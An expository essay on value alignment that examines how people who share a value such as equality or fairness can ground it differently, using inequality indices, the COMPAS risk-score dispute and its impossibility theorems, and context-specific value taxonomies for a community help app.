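# Resolving conflicts over what a shared value means in practice

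## What it means to ground a value, and how two groundings conflict

Value alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make computer systems act in accordance with human values. Much of it deals with people who care about different things, but people who share a value can also disagree about what it means. Everyone on a city council may want taxes to be fair, but some think this means richer residents should pay a larger share of their income, while others think all residents should pay the same share. People can live with such a disagreement for a long time by writing "fair" into a statute and arguing about cases as they come up. But a program that has to pick between two tax schedules needs a rule that scores each one, or at least determines which is fairer.

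Most of the formal work on this problem comes from the study of multiagent systems, in which several autonomous programs interact, usually on behalf of people. In *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, Osman (2025) observes that AI researchers have usually specified values with labels such as "fairness" without formally defining what the labels mean. A *value label* is the word itself. A *grounding* is a rule that determines how well each state, action or option satisfies the value. A *weight* is how much a person cares about that value compared with others. A person's groundings and weights together make up their *value system*.

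### From a word to an ordering

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, put these ideas in mathematical form. They start from a list of value labels, v₁ to vₘ, and a set of options, which might be train routes or the outcomes of government policies. For each label there is an ordering of the options, possibly with ties, by how well they align with that value. The grounding is the whole set of these orderings, one per value. A function gᵢ represents the ordering for vᵢ if it gives higher numbers to better-aligned options. A person's overall ranking of the options then comes from a weighted sum,

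score(e) = w₁g₁(e) + w₂g₂(e) + … + wₘgₘ(e),

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reserve the term "value system" for the overall ranking itself. Including the groundings and weights is useful here, because two people can arrive at the same ranking from different ones.)

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two car routes and two values, efficiency and sustainability. It grounds efficiency in travel time and sustainability in fuel use, and scores both as negative numbers because less of each is better. A short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city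 route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway totals 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The highway has the higher total, so the driver takes it, even though it is slower and the driver cares most about speed.

They also warn that the result depends on the units. If the driver records time in units half as long, both efficiency scores double. The same two-to-one weights now give −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the highway, so the choice flips, even though nobody has changed their mind about which route is faster or which burns less fuel. A weighted sum uses the scores, which hold more information than their ordering, so people who agree on every ordering may still have to agree on a scale.

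An earlier formalism comes from Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, who treat a value as a preference over states of the world. For a given person, a given value and any two states, a number between −1 and 1 expresses how much the person prefers the second state to the first with respect to that value. The number has to depend on properties relevant to the value. For equality between men and women, equal salaries and equal parental leave are relevant, and whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 is not. Sierra and colleagues leave open how to get from the properties to the number, and a good deal of disagreement fits into that gap. One person might look at pay for the same job, and another at the average pay of all women and all men. (Later work arranges such properties in taxonomies and lets them vary with context.)

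Sierra and colleagues attach every preference to a particular person, so their notation can directly express a disagreement about a single value. The 2025 model has one grounding for a whole society, on the assumption that its members share it, and represents the differences between people in the weights. Representing a disagreement over meaning in that model requires giving each party its own ordering for the same label. Two parties then have a *grounding conflict* over a label when one party's ordering ranks at least one pair of options in a way that the other's does not.

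### A worked example: two measures of equality

Income equality is a convenient test case because economists have already grounded it many times over. Osman names the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index as three of the many formulas for income inequality. Take ten people who share 100 units of income in one of two ways:

A = (5, 5, 5, 5, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 20)

B = (2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 18, 19, 19)

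The Gini index compares every person's income with every other person's. *Harnessing the Fifth Element of Distributional Statistics for Psychological Science* defines it as half the average gap between all pairs, divided by the mean. One can calculate it by adding up the gaps between the 45 pairs of people and dividing by 1,000, which is the number of people times their total income. In A, 20 pairs have a gap of 7, four have a gap of 15 and five have a gap of 8, so the gaps total 240 and the Gini is 0.24. In B, the gaps total 320 and the Gini is 0.32. A lower Gini means more equality, so A is the more equal distribution.

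Cobham and Sumner (2013) explain the Palma ratio in *Is It All About the Tails?* as the income of the richest tenth divided by the income of the poorest four tenths. In A the richest person has 20 and the poorest four have 20 between them, a ratio of 1.00. In B the figures are 19 and 20, a ratio of 0.95. A lower ratio again means more equality, so this time B is more equal.

| Measure | A | B | More equal |
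|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.24 | 0.32 | A |
| Theil index | 0.11 | 0.19 | A |
| Palma ratio | 1.00 | 0.95 | B |
| Share of the richest tenth | 20% | 19% | B |

The split arises because the Palma ratio depends only on the total that the poorest four people hold and on what the single richest person holds. The Gini index also reflects that two people in B live on 2 and 3 units while nobody in A has less than 5, and that B has two more people almost as rich as the richest. Someone who worries mainly about a single dominant fortune therefore has a reason to use the Palma ratio, while someone who worries about gaps throughout the population has a reason to use the Gini.

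Technical requirements do not settle the matter. A standard one, the Pigou-Dalton principle, rules out any measure that rises when money passes from a richer person to a poorer one. Neither the Gini nor the Palma ever does this, although the Palma often does not change at all. The two can still disagree about A and B because the distributions' Lorenz curves cross. A Lorenz curve plots the share of income held by the poorest tenth, the poorest two tenths and so on. When one curve lies above another throughout, indices that respect the principle do not contradict each other. Here, the poorest half holds 32 units in A and 28 in B, but the poorest nine tenths hold 80 in A and 81 in B. *Weak orderings for intersecting Lorenz curves* notes that in such cases even indices that respect the Lorenz order may disagree. Cobham and Sumner recall a comparison of Britain and West Germany in the early 1970s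 by the economist Anthony Atkinson. The poorer half of the population had a larger share in West Germany, but Britain was less unequal by the Gini index. Atkinson concluded that people present such indices as purely scientific, although the choice of an index involves values about how income should be distributed.

A and B are invented, and real countries seldom look like them. Cobham and Sumner found that the two income shares in the Palma ratio account for 99 to 100 per cent of the variation in the Gini index across the standard datasets. This is probably because the people between the poorest four tenths and the richest tenth receive about half of national income nearly everywhere. Their fitted formula for the Gini is roughly 0.55 times the top share, minus 1.2 times the bottom share, plus 0.42. It predicts about 0.29 for A and 0.28 for B, well off the true values. The middle five people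 in B, with 8, 8, 8, 18 and 19, are too unequal among themselves for the formula to fit. Cobham and Sumner's finding suggests that these two groundings seldom conflict in comparisons of whole countries. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality* also finds that the usual measures mostly agree across countries, but it adds that the trend within a country, or the effect of a particular policy, can look different from one measure to the next. A program that recommends policies mostly makes these narrower comparisons.

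### Four disagreements that look the same

Two officials who argue over whether to adopt A or B may ground their values in the same way and differ only in how they weight them. Both may accept that A is more equal, for example, while one prefers B because it rewards some scarce skill and she cares more about that. We can find out by asking about one value at a time. In their 2025 model, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep two sets of answers for each person, one on which option is better aligned with each value and one on which option the person prefers overall. If two people's answers about single values match but their overall preferences do not, they weight the values differently. In the car example, all drivers can agree that the city route is faster and the highway cleaner, but those who give efficiency more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability will go through the city.

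This test is only as good as the specification of the grounding. The 2025 paper applies its method to 388 Swiss rail travellers and grounds comfort in fewer changes of train and shorter intervals between trains. In 28 per cent of the comparisons, one route was better on one of these and no better on the other, and the researchers left the model to learn the ranking. When they fitted one set of weights to everybody, nearly all the weight (0.99) went to comfort. They suspect that the model had ranked the open cases to fit people's choices. If so, the weight partly results from the incomplete definition of comfort and can't be read simply as how much travellers care about it.

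People can also disagree because they hold different factual beliefs. In the model of Sierra and colleagues, preferences attach to states of the world, and actions and norms lead from one state to another. Two people can therefore rank all the states identically and still disagree about a tax, because they expect it to lead to different states. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, gives the example of people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer but agree on what "murderer" means, so clarifying the word won't settle their dispute. The test is to stipulate the facts, by having both parties judge fully described outcomes instead of policies whose effects they have to guess. For A and B, all ten incomes are given, but the stipulation also has to cover their consequences. Cobham and Sumner suggest that people may care about inequality because extreme concentrations of income do damage,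 for instance through conflict. An official who favours the Palma ratio for that reason might give it up if this belief about the effects of concentration proved false.

Measurement error is a fault in the numbers and has nothing to do with anyone's view of equality. Statisticians often calculate Gini indices from grouped data, such as the income shares of a few large groups, and estimate the rest. Suppose they know only the totals for the poorest four people in B, the middle five and the richest one, and crudely assume equal incomes within each group. The Gini for B is then 0.234 instead of 0.32, while A stays at 0.24 because incomes within its groups are equal. B now looks slightly more equal than A by the Gini as well, so the conflict with the Palma ratio disappears. Errors can therefore hide a grounding conflict, and they can also create the appearance of one. Actual methods fit a smooth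 curve and are much more accurate. Cobham and Sumner cite tests in which the bias normally stayed below 1 per cent for income distributions with a single peak, though it could be larger, in either direction, for those with several. One can check for error by holding each party's rule fixed and improving the data. If the disagreement shrinks, at least part of it was error. Better data will not shrink a disagreement that arises because one office applies the Gini to income before tax and another to income after tax, since the choice of what to measure is part of the grounding.

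The last possibility is that the dispute is merely verbal. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. In his opening example, from William James, a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel, though they agree about exactly how both move. To detect such cases, Chalmers proposes that the parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they can still state a disagreement. If each has a definition, they can put subscripts on the word, with "equal₁" meaning having a low Gini and "equal₂" a low Palma ratio. Both officials will agree that A is more equal₁ and B more equal₂. If they were compiling a glossary, they would have nothing left to dispute. But if they are advising a treasury that will enact A or B, they can still disagree,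 without using the word "equal", about whether it is worse that two people have only 2 and 3 or that one person has 20.

Under Chalmers's procedure, a leftover disagreement about how people ought to use the word does not count, since it is still about the word. Banning "good" may leave a speaker with no terms for stating a real moral disagreement, and banning "fair", "just" and "equitable" comes close to that. Chalmers also grants that some verbal questions have serious practical consequences, as when a court must decide what counts as murder or marriage. If a law obliges an agency to reduce "inequality", the meaning of the word helps decide who gets what. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) points out that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over, so wrongly diagnosing a dispute as merely verbal would do harm here.

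### One value or two?

Even if a disagreement passes all four tests, the parties may care about two different things that share one word. The standard way for philosophers to resist this conclusion is to distinguish a concept from its conceptions. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* made the distinction famous, and *Re-engineering contested concepts* (Brun, 2022) explains it. According to Rawls, people share the concept of justice if they agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They hold different conceptions of justice if they differ over which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Because they share the concept, they are not talking past each other. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the distinction in his theory of law. It also applies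 to everyday instructions. The encyclopedia entry *Essentially contested concept* notes that people ordered to act fairly have to develop their own conception of fairness. In these terms, a grounding is a conception worked out in enough detail for a machine to apply.

Rawls's distinction leaves room for eventual agreement on the best conception, as the online glossary Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) stresses. The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought people would never reach such agreement on some concepts. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagines a championship in a game something like skittles, with no points and no judges. Each team has its own style, with one bowling for speed, another for direction, and others for height or spin. The team that plays best is the champion, and every team's supporters insist that theirs plays best. No general principle can settle the dispute, but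 the supporters can still give reasons for their views.

Gallie calls concepts like this one essentially contested, and gives conditions for them. The concept must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently by importance, and it must be open to change in ways nobody can predict. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the word, and must have some appreciation of their criteria. Gallie's examples are art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life.

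He raises the obvious objection that perhaps one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and they are wrong to believe they are playing the same game. He replies with two further conditions. All sides must derive their use of the concept from an original exemplar they all accept as authoritative, such as an admired early team. It must also be at least plausible that competition between them preserves or develops what was good in the exemplar. He admits that this defence is highly conditional, and in the case of democracy he wonders whether the rivalry does more to increase conflict than to improve anything.

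The demand for an exemplar can be used as a test, and equality of income does well on it. If each of the ten people has 10 units, the Gini index is 0 and the Palma ratio is 0.25. These are the lowest possible values, and no other distribution reaches either. If one person has everything, both measures are at their worst. Supporters of the two indices therefore agree on what perfect equality and its opposite are, but disagree about the distributions in between. Their rivalry has also been of some use, because in arguing for the Palma ratio, Cobham and Sumner discovered that the Gini indices in common use carry much less information about the full distribution than economists had supposed.

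Fairness does less well. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) note that people can ground it in balanced give and take or in an equal distribution of workload. If one member of a team did most of the work last month, she would be due a lighter month under give and take but not under equal workload. Gallie finds a similar split in social justice, between rewarding individuals according to merit and securing a decent life for all who co-operate. A strict believer in merit would see equal pay for very unequal work as clearly unjust, so the two sides may not share even their clearest examples. Gallie replies that any morality worth the name includes both ideas. That may be true, but it is equally consistent with the view that these are two separate values and most people hold both.

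Critics have made the same point against the concept-conception distinction. Brun argues that the supposed common core is sometimes only a broader term. Theorists of direct and of representative democracy can agree on "democracy" in a general sense and still misunderstand each other because each has a particular kind in mind. Other disputes are about the core itself. Brun cites Christine Swanton's work on freedom, where theorists disagree even about the logical form of the concept. Some of Rawls's opponents rejected his concept of justice along with his conception, and insisted on the traditional idea of giving each person their due. Bosworth, in *What Even is the Concept / Conception Distinction in Political Philosophy?*, argues that every attempt to identify one concept uniting the rival conceptions backfires. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, judges that attempts to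 make a firm case that Gallie's essentially contested concepts exist have arguably failed.

Brun suggests that people may not need a common definition to stay on the same subject. Agreement on some clear instances and non-instances, or on a few necessary conditions, may be enough. A designer probably can't hope to establish more than that, and can check for such agreement by asking people.

The formal models can represent this disagreement as being about one value or two, so they do not settle which it is. If we keep the single label "equality" and give each official a separate ordering, the disagreement is a grounding conflict. If we list "low Gini" and "low Palma" as two values, both officials accept both orderings and differ only in their weights. The test for weights described earlier therefore works only once somebody has fixed the list of labels. Splitting the label does not tell the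 treasury whether to enact A or B, but it affects how the officials can deal with each other. People with different weights can look for a compromise without either having to be wrong, whereas people who dispute a single value each think the other has misunderstood it and will try to change the other's mind. Gallie believed that such attempts could be rational even without a final verdict, since a good argument for one side can properly win over a waverer and give its firmest opponents something to answer. He hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would argue better, though he conceded that some might give up on persuasion and turn to force.

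## When rival groundings of fairness cannot all be met

The officials who disagree about the Gini index and the Palma ratio could at least find a distribution that satisfies both sides, since both measures are lowest when everyone has the same income. Some groundings of fairness cannot be satisfied together. The standard example is COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that gives US criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10.

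### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who had a new arrest within two years. It counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
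|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, score 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, score 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The base rate (p) is the share of a group that reoffends. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders the program flags as high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders it fails to flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

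ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high score. Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same risk in both groups, 63 and 59 per cent. Chouldechova (2017) reports in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that other researchers defended COMPAS on the related ground of calibration, which requires each separate score to mean the same risk in both groups. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy Northpointe's customers, who are mainly judges, but that it looks very different to a defendant wrongly flagged by the program.

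Both sides could accept all the figures in the table and still disagree. Suppose a rival program had COMPAS's overall error rates in both groups, 32 per cent for false positives and 37 per cent for false negatives. Because the groups' base rates differ, its PPV would be 67 per cent for Black defendants and 56 per cent for white defendants. The rival would be fairer than COMPAS by ProPublica's measure but less fair by Northpointe's, so the disagreement is a grounding conflict.

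Better data would not remove the conflict. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Critics also objected that a score of 5 was too low a cut-off. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

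### Why the measures cannot all match

Chouldechova showed that some imbalance was unavoidable. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For every flag that is right there are (1 − PPV)/PPV that are wrong. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

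If two groups each have 300 reoffenders, and a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both, it flags 210 reoffenders and 140 other people in each group. Suppose the first group has 600 members and the second has 1,000, so their base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. The 140 people wrongly flagged are then out of 300 non-reoffenders in the first group and 700 in the second, which gives FPRs of about 0.47 and 0.20.

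For COMPAS, the formula gives false positive rates of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. Even with identical PPVs and false negative rates in the two groups, the false positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Northpointe could instead have equalised the PPV and the false positive rate by letting the false negative rates diverge further, but Chouldechova calculates that this would have meant missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 per cent.

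Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, read as probabilities. It concerns three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score for reoffenders is the same in both groups, and the average score for non-reoffenders is also the same in both groups. A method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

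The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x that of non-reoffenders. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

If two groups have the same x and y but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, giving everybody the same score meets all three conditions but is useless for telling people apart.

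The conflict doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to human judges as much as to software. It also arises with other measures. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) lists later proofs that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration, and that any two of calibration, equal error rates and equal rates of selection are incompatible.

### From arithmetic to a choice

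It is tempting to conclude from these results that somebody must choose which kind of fairness to have. That conclusion needs several premises, and the theorems supply only the link between them:

1. Fairness requires both equal error rates and equal predictive values (or calibration).
2. The groups have different base rates, and the institution has to take these as given.
3. Nobody can predict the outcome perfectly.
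4. Meeting a requirement means meeting it exactly, or at least more closely than the arithmetic permits.
5. The institution will go on basing the decision on predictions.

If all five are true, any program the institution adopts will violate some requirement of fairness. The mathematics provides no ranking of the requirements, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to rank them, so adopting a program means choosing between them. An institution can make this choice inadvertently because, as Green (2021) notes in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, machine-learning models typically satisfy the calibration family of measures by default. A designer who does not consider the choice will therefore tend to side with Northpointe.

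The premise that prediction is imperfect is hard to deny here, because COMPAS misclassified about 35 per cent of the defendants in ProPublica's data. Critics have challenged the other four premises.

### Is near enough good enough?

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues point out that practitioners rarely insist on exact equality. The researchers let the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value (PPV) each differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. Many combinations of the three measures then meet all three limits when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and in some cases 20. They also examined 32 pairings of a prediction task with a sensitive attribute in real data, such as Ukrainian exam results by sex. In all but three, they could select some fraction of the people in a way that kept all three gaps small without lowering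 the PPV.

The base rates in the COMPAS data, 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, are just close enough to allow gaps of only 5 points on all three measures. A program would satisfy Chouldechova's formula with a PPV of 64 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants, false negative rates of 50 and 45 per cent, and false positive rates of 30 and 25 per cent. It would also miss nearly half of all reoffenders, compared with 37 per cent for COMPAS. This example is consistent with a second theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, that even approximate fairness on all three of their conditions requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, because base rates 12 points apart can count as approximately equal for someone who tolerates gaps of 5 points.

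This reply has two limits. Bell and colleagues made their selections using the known outcomes, so they showed that fair selections exist but left open whether a program could find them in advance. The tolerance also needs justification, because five points of false positive rate among the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend is about 90 people. Bell and colleagues recommend consulting stakeholders before setting the tolerance, so a choice remains, though it is less stark than choosing one fairness measure over another.

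Recent work suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives an algorithm that turns calibrated scores into yes-or-no decisions with exactly equal predictive values, so that a "yes" is equally likely to be correct in every group, and so is a "no". On American credit scores, accuracy fell from 88.2 to 86.8 per cent. On census income data, it fell from 81.9 to 81.7 per cent, with very nearly equal predictive values.

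The loss on the rival measure can be much larger. In ProPublica's data, 35 per cent of low-scoring Black defendants reoffended, compared with 29 per cent of low-scoring white defendants, so Northpointe's defence fits high scores better than low ones. To make both labels mean exactly the same for white defendants as they now do for Black defendants, a court would have to flag 16 per cent of white defendants instead of 35 per cent. Their false positive rate would drop to about 10 per cent and their false negative rate would rise to about 75 per cent, so the gap in false positives that ProPublica complained of would grow from 21 points to 35. Benger and Ligett's algorithm can look for the rule with the smallest remaining gap in error rates, often with little loss of accuracy, but it can't generally remove the gap.

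An intermediate position may be more attractive than either extreme. Benger and Ligett (2025) found in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* that relaxed versions of the two requirements trade off along a convex curve when the data reveal group membership. On such a curve, the first small concession on one measure brings the largest improvement on the other.

How well a correction works also varies greatly by dataset and measure. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that, for one model trained on student data, a correction aimed at error rates cut the gap in those rates by 64 per cent, while one aimed at selection rates cut the gap in those rates by only 9 per cent. For a model trained on medical spending data, the figures were 12 and 81 per cent. In a lending dataset, a correction reduced the ratio between income groups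 from 2.8 to almost exactly 1, but it did so by predicting default for about 40 per cent of borrowers at every income level. The size of the trade-off in one application is therefore unlikely to hold in another.

### Do all these measures ground fairness?

Another response is to deny that fairness requires meeting every measure. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that none of eleven such measures, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for a fair prediction. In a simple version of his argument, two rooms each hold twenty people, and each person carries a biased coin. In the first room, ten of the coins land heads 90 per cent of the time and ten land heads 10 per cent of the time. In the second room, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. A program reads the bias of each coin and predicts heads whenever the chance of heads is above 50 per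 cent.

No program could predict better, and this one ignores which room a person is in. The base rate is 50 per cent in both rooms, yet the program's expected false positive rate is 10 per cent in the first and 40 per cent in the second. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness but do not constitute it. The example does not support Northpointe's own measure either, since the PPV is 90 per cent in one room and 60 per cent in the other. It leaves only calibration as a possible requirement of fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, similarly argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for procedural fairness, though he adds that this does not make the use of COMPAS fair.

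One objection is that people are not coins, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute put it in the title of its summary of the debate. The program in the example gets each person's true chance from that person's own coin, whereas a risk score is an estimate based on what other people with similar records did. Relying on other people's records also makes calibration less secure than it looks. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes the common view that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups, and connects the problem to the choice of reference class. For example, high COMPAS scores meant roughly the same risk for Black and white defendants, but ProPublica found that 61 per cent of the men rated high-risk reoffended, compared with only 48 per cent of the women.

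One counterexample shows that equal error rates are not always necessary for fairness, but they may still matter in a criminal court. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that violating calibration is unfair in some cases and not in others, and that conclusions drawn from single examples about either measure do not generalise. Hedden separates predictions from the decisions people base on them. The difference matters here because court decisions can send people to jail, while the predictions in his coin example have no such consequence. Chouldechova considers a policy under which defendants rated high-risk get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average penalties then equals the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the range of penalties. If penalties range from nothing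 to twelve months, the COMPAS figures imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts.

The purpose of a decision can narrow the list of fairness criteria it should meet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. This seems partly right, and it weakens the premise that fairness always requires meeting every criterion at once. But bail has more than one purpose. A judge who wants to protect the public has reason to care about calibration, which concerns what a high score means, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to care about false positives, which can lead to needless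 detention.

### Changing the base rates or the decision

The theorems do not apply when base rates are equal, so some researchers try to equalise them. Part of the measured difference may be an artefact, because the data record arrests rather than offences. Chouldechova notes that American police had solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes in the statistics of the time. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates are wrong. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) assumes that differences in base rates come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. Correcting the data on that assumption removes the conflict between the measures. However, the resulting scores would describe a world without the discrimination, and could be badly calibrated to the arrests that actually follow. Whether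 to use them depends on what causes the difference and whether a court should disregard it, and the original parties may well disagree about that too.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider changing people's behaviour instead of the data. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule partly based on how an institution will classify them and the consequences of that classification. The institution first equalises error rates across groups, randomising some decisions if necessary. It then adjusts each group's fines or rewards until both groups comply at the same rate. Error rates and predictive values now match across groups, but two people who receive the same decision may face different fines. Penn and Patty treat equal consequences as a further requirement of fairness. They show that it cannot in general be met together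 with all the others, although it can in a broad set of circumstances. The institution therefore often replaces one conflict with another, but this may be worthwhile if people find, for example, income-scaled fines easier to accept than unequal error rates.

The remaining option is to change what the prediction is for. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed is open to objection whatever the error rates are. He thinks fairness measures are diagnostics that may reveal a problem in the wider system, and that designers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. Some risk scores are already used to offer people support instead of penalizing them. Chouldechova's formula still applies to those scores, but a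 false positive then means someone gets help they did not need, so the group with more false positives has much less to complain about. Merely withdrawing the software would achieve less, because if judges kept detaining people based on their own estimates of risk, the same theorem would apply to those estimates.

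## Giving each context its own grounding

A court has to apply the same rule to everyone, so rival groundings of fairness conflict there. In other settings, people may be able to keep their groundings separate. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) ground gender equality at work in equal pay and career advancement for equal work, and at home in an even division of domestic tasks. Each of these rules is a *context-indexed grounding*, meaning that it holds only in a stated context. An employer can use the first and a couple the second, and neither has to persuade anyone to switch.

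### A graph from labels to properties

*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents a value as a taxonomy (N, E, I) of nodes, arrows and importances. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity", and others are *property nodes*, which are conditions a computer can check. The arrows run from general concepts to more specific ones and never form a loop. A concept can have several parents. For example, "equal treatment" falls under both "social justice" and "equality". Property nodes can only be at the end of a branch, and a branch may go without one until somebody works out how to check it.

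The function I gives each node an importance, for instance between −1 for a value someone opposes and 1 for a value of the utmost importance, or leaves it undefined. Osman and d'Inverno require a label's importance to be an average of the importances directly beneath it, and their algorithm uses the simple mean. Only averages meet all the conditions they argue for: the order of the nodes beneath should not matter, the label should have the same importance as those nodes when they are all equal, and raising the importance of one of them should never lower the label's.

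Importance does two jobs in this model. On "fairness" it acts as a weight, to set against the weights of other values. On the property nodes, the relative sizes help determine what fairness means, because a property with zero importance has no effect on which options count as fairer. A community can therefore change its grounding just by changing the numbers at the bottom of the graph. A *context-based taxonomy* keeps the nodes and arrows of the general taxonomy and replaces the importances with new ones for the context. To construct one:

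1. Add any concept or property that the context needs and the general taxonomy lacks.
2. Give every property node an importance for this context, with zero for those that are irrelevant.
3. Work out the importance of each label by averaging, and repeat until no new numbers appear. A label with no numbers anywhere beneath it takes the average of its siblings.
4. If the graph has become hard to read, hide the branches that lead only to properties with zero importance.

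Osman and d'Inverno leave open how to get the numbers in step 2. People might supply them, or a program might learn them from similar contexts. The algorithm can record what a community means by fairness only after somebody has found that out. Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that a machine could score behaviour using the property nodes alone. The labels are there for people, who can see from the graph how a new grounding relates to the old one and discuss whether to adopt it.

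### Two communities on one app

Their running example is uHelp, a phone app from their research institute in Catalonia that lets people ask others in their social network for everyday help, such as lending chairs for a party. In discussions with an association of single parents in Barcelona, fairness came to mean balanced give and take, because the parents wanted to stop people from constantly asking for help without ever offering it. A community that supports older people rejected this definition because its older members were supposed to feel free to ask for help without volunteering. That community took fairness to mean that the volunteers should share the work evenly.

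Suppose six people complete twelve tasks a month. In March, two older members make six requests each, and the other four do three tasks each. In April, everybody helps as often as they ask for help, but one person does four tasks, one does three, one does two and the others do one each. April is fairer under the single parents' grounding, and March is fairer under the other community's. An app that used one grounding for both communities would misjudge fairness in one of them.

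Osman and d'Inverno put three properties at the bottom of the graph:

- *Offers*: a member's requests for help are in proportion to her offers of help.
- *Chosen*: her requests are in proportion to the number of times others have chosen her to help.
- *Even split*: the tasks are spread over the volunteers evenly, within a set tolerance.

They imagine that the designers began with *chosen* and added *offers* after the app had stopped some people from asking for help because nobody ever took up their offers. *Chosen* also has an arithmetical problem. If every request finds exactly one helper, the total help given equals the total number of requests, so one member can give more than she asks for only if another asks for more than he gives. Somebody would therefore break a strict rule in every month that was not perfectly balanced. An earlier version of the model, *Human Values in Multi-Agent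 Systems* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023), lets a member's requests reach 125 per cent of the help that member has given.

The community supporting older people gives the three properties importances of 0, 0 and 0.9. Osman and d'Inverno then suppose that the single parents see the new property, like it, and revise their own importances to 0.8, 0 and 0.7. The last two columns of the table follow from these numbers.

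| Community | Offers | Chosen | Even split | Fairness, averaged over the whole graph | Fairness, with zero branches removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting older people | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Single parents, revised | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

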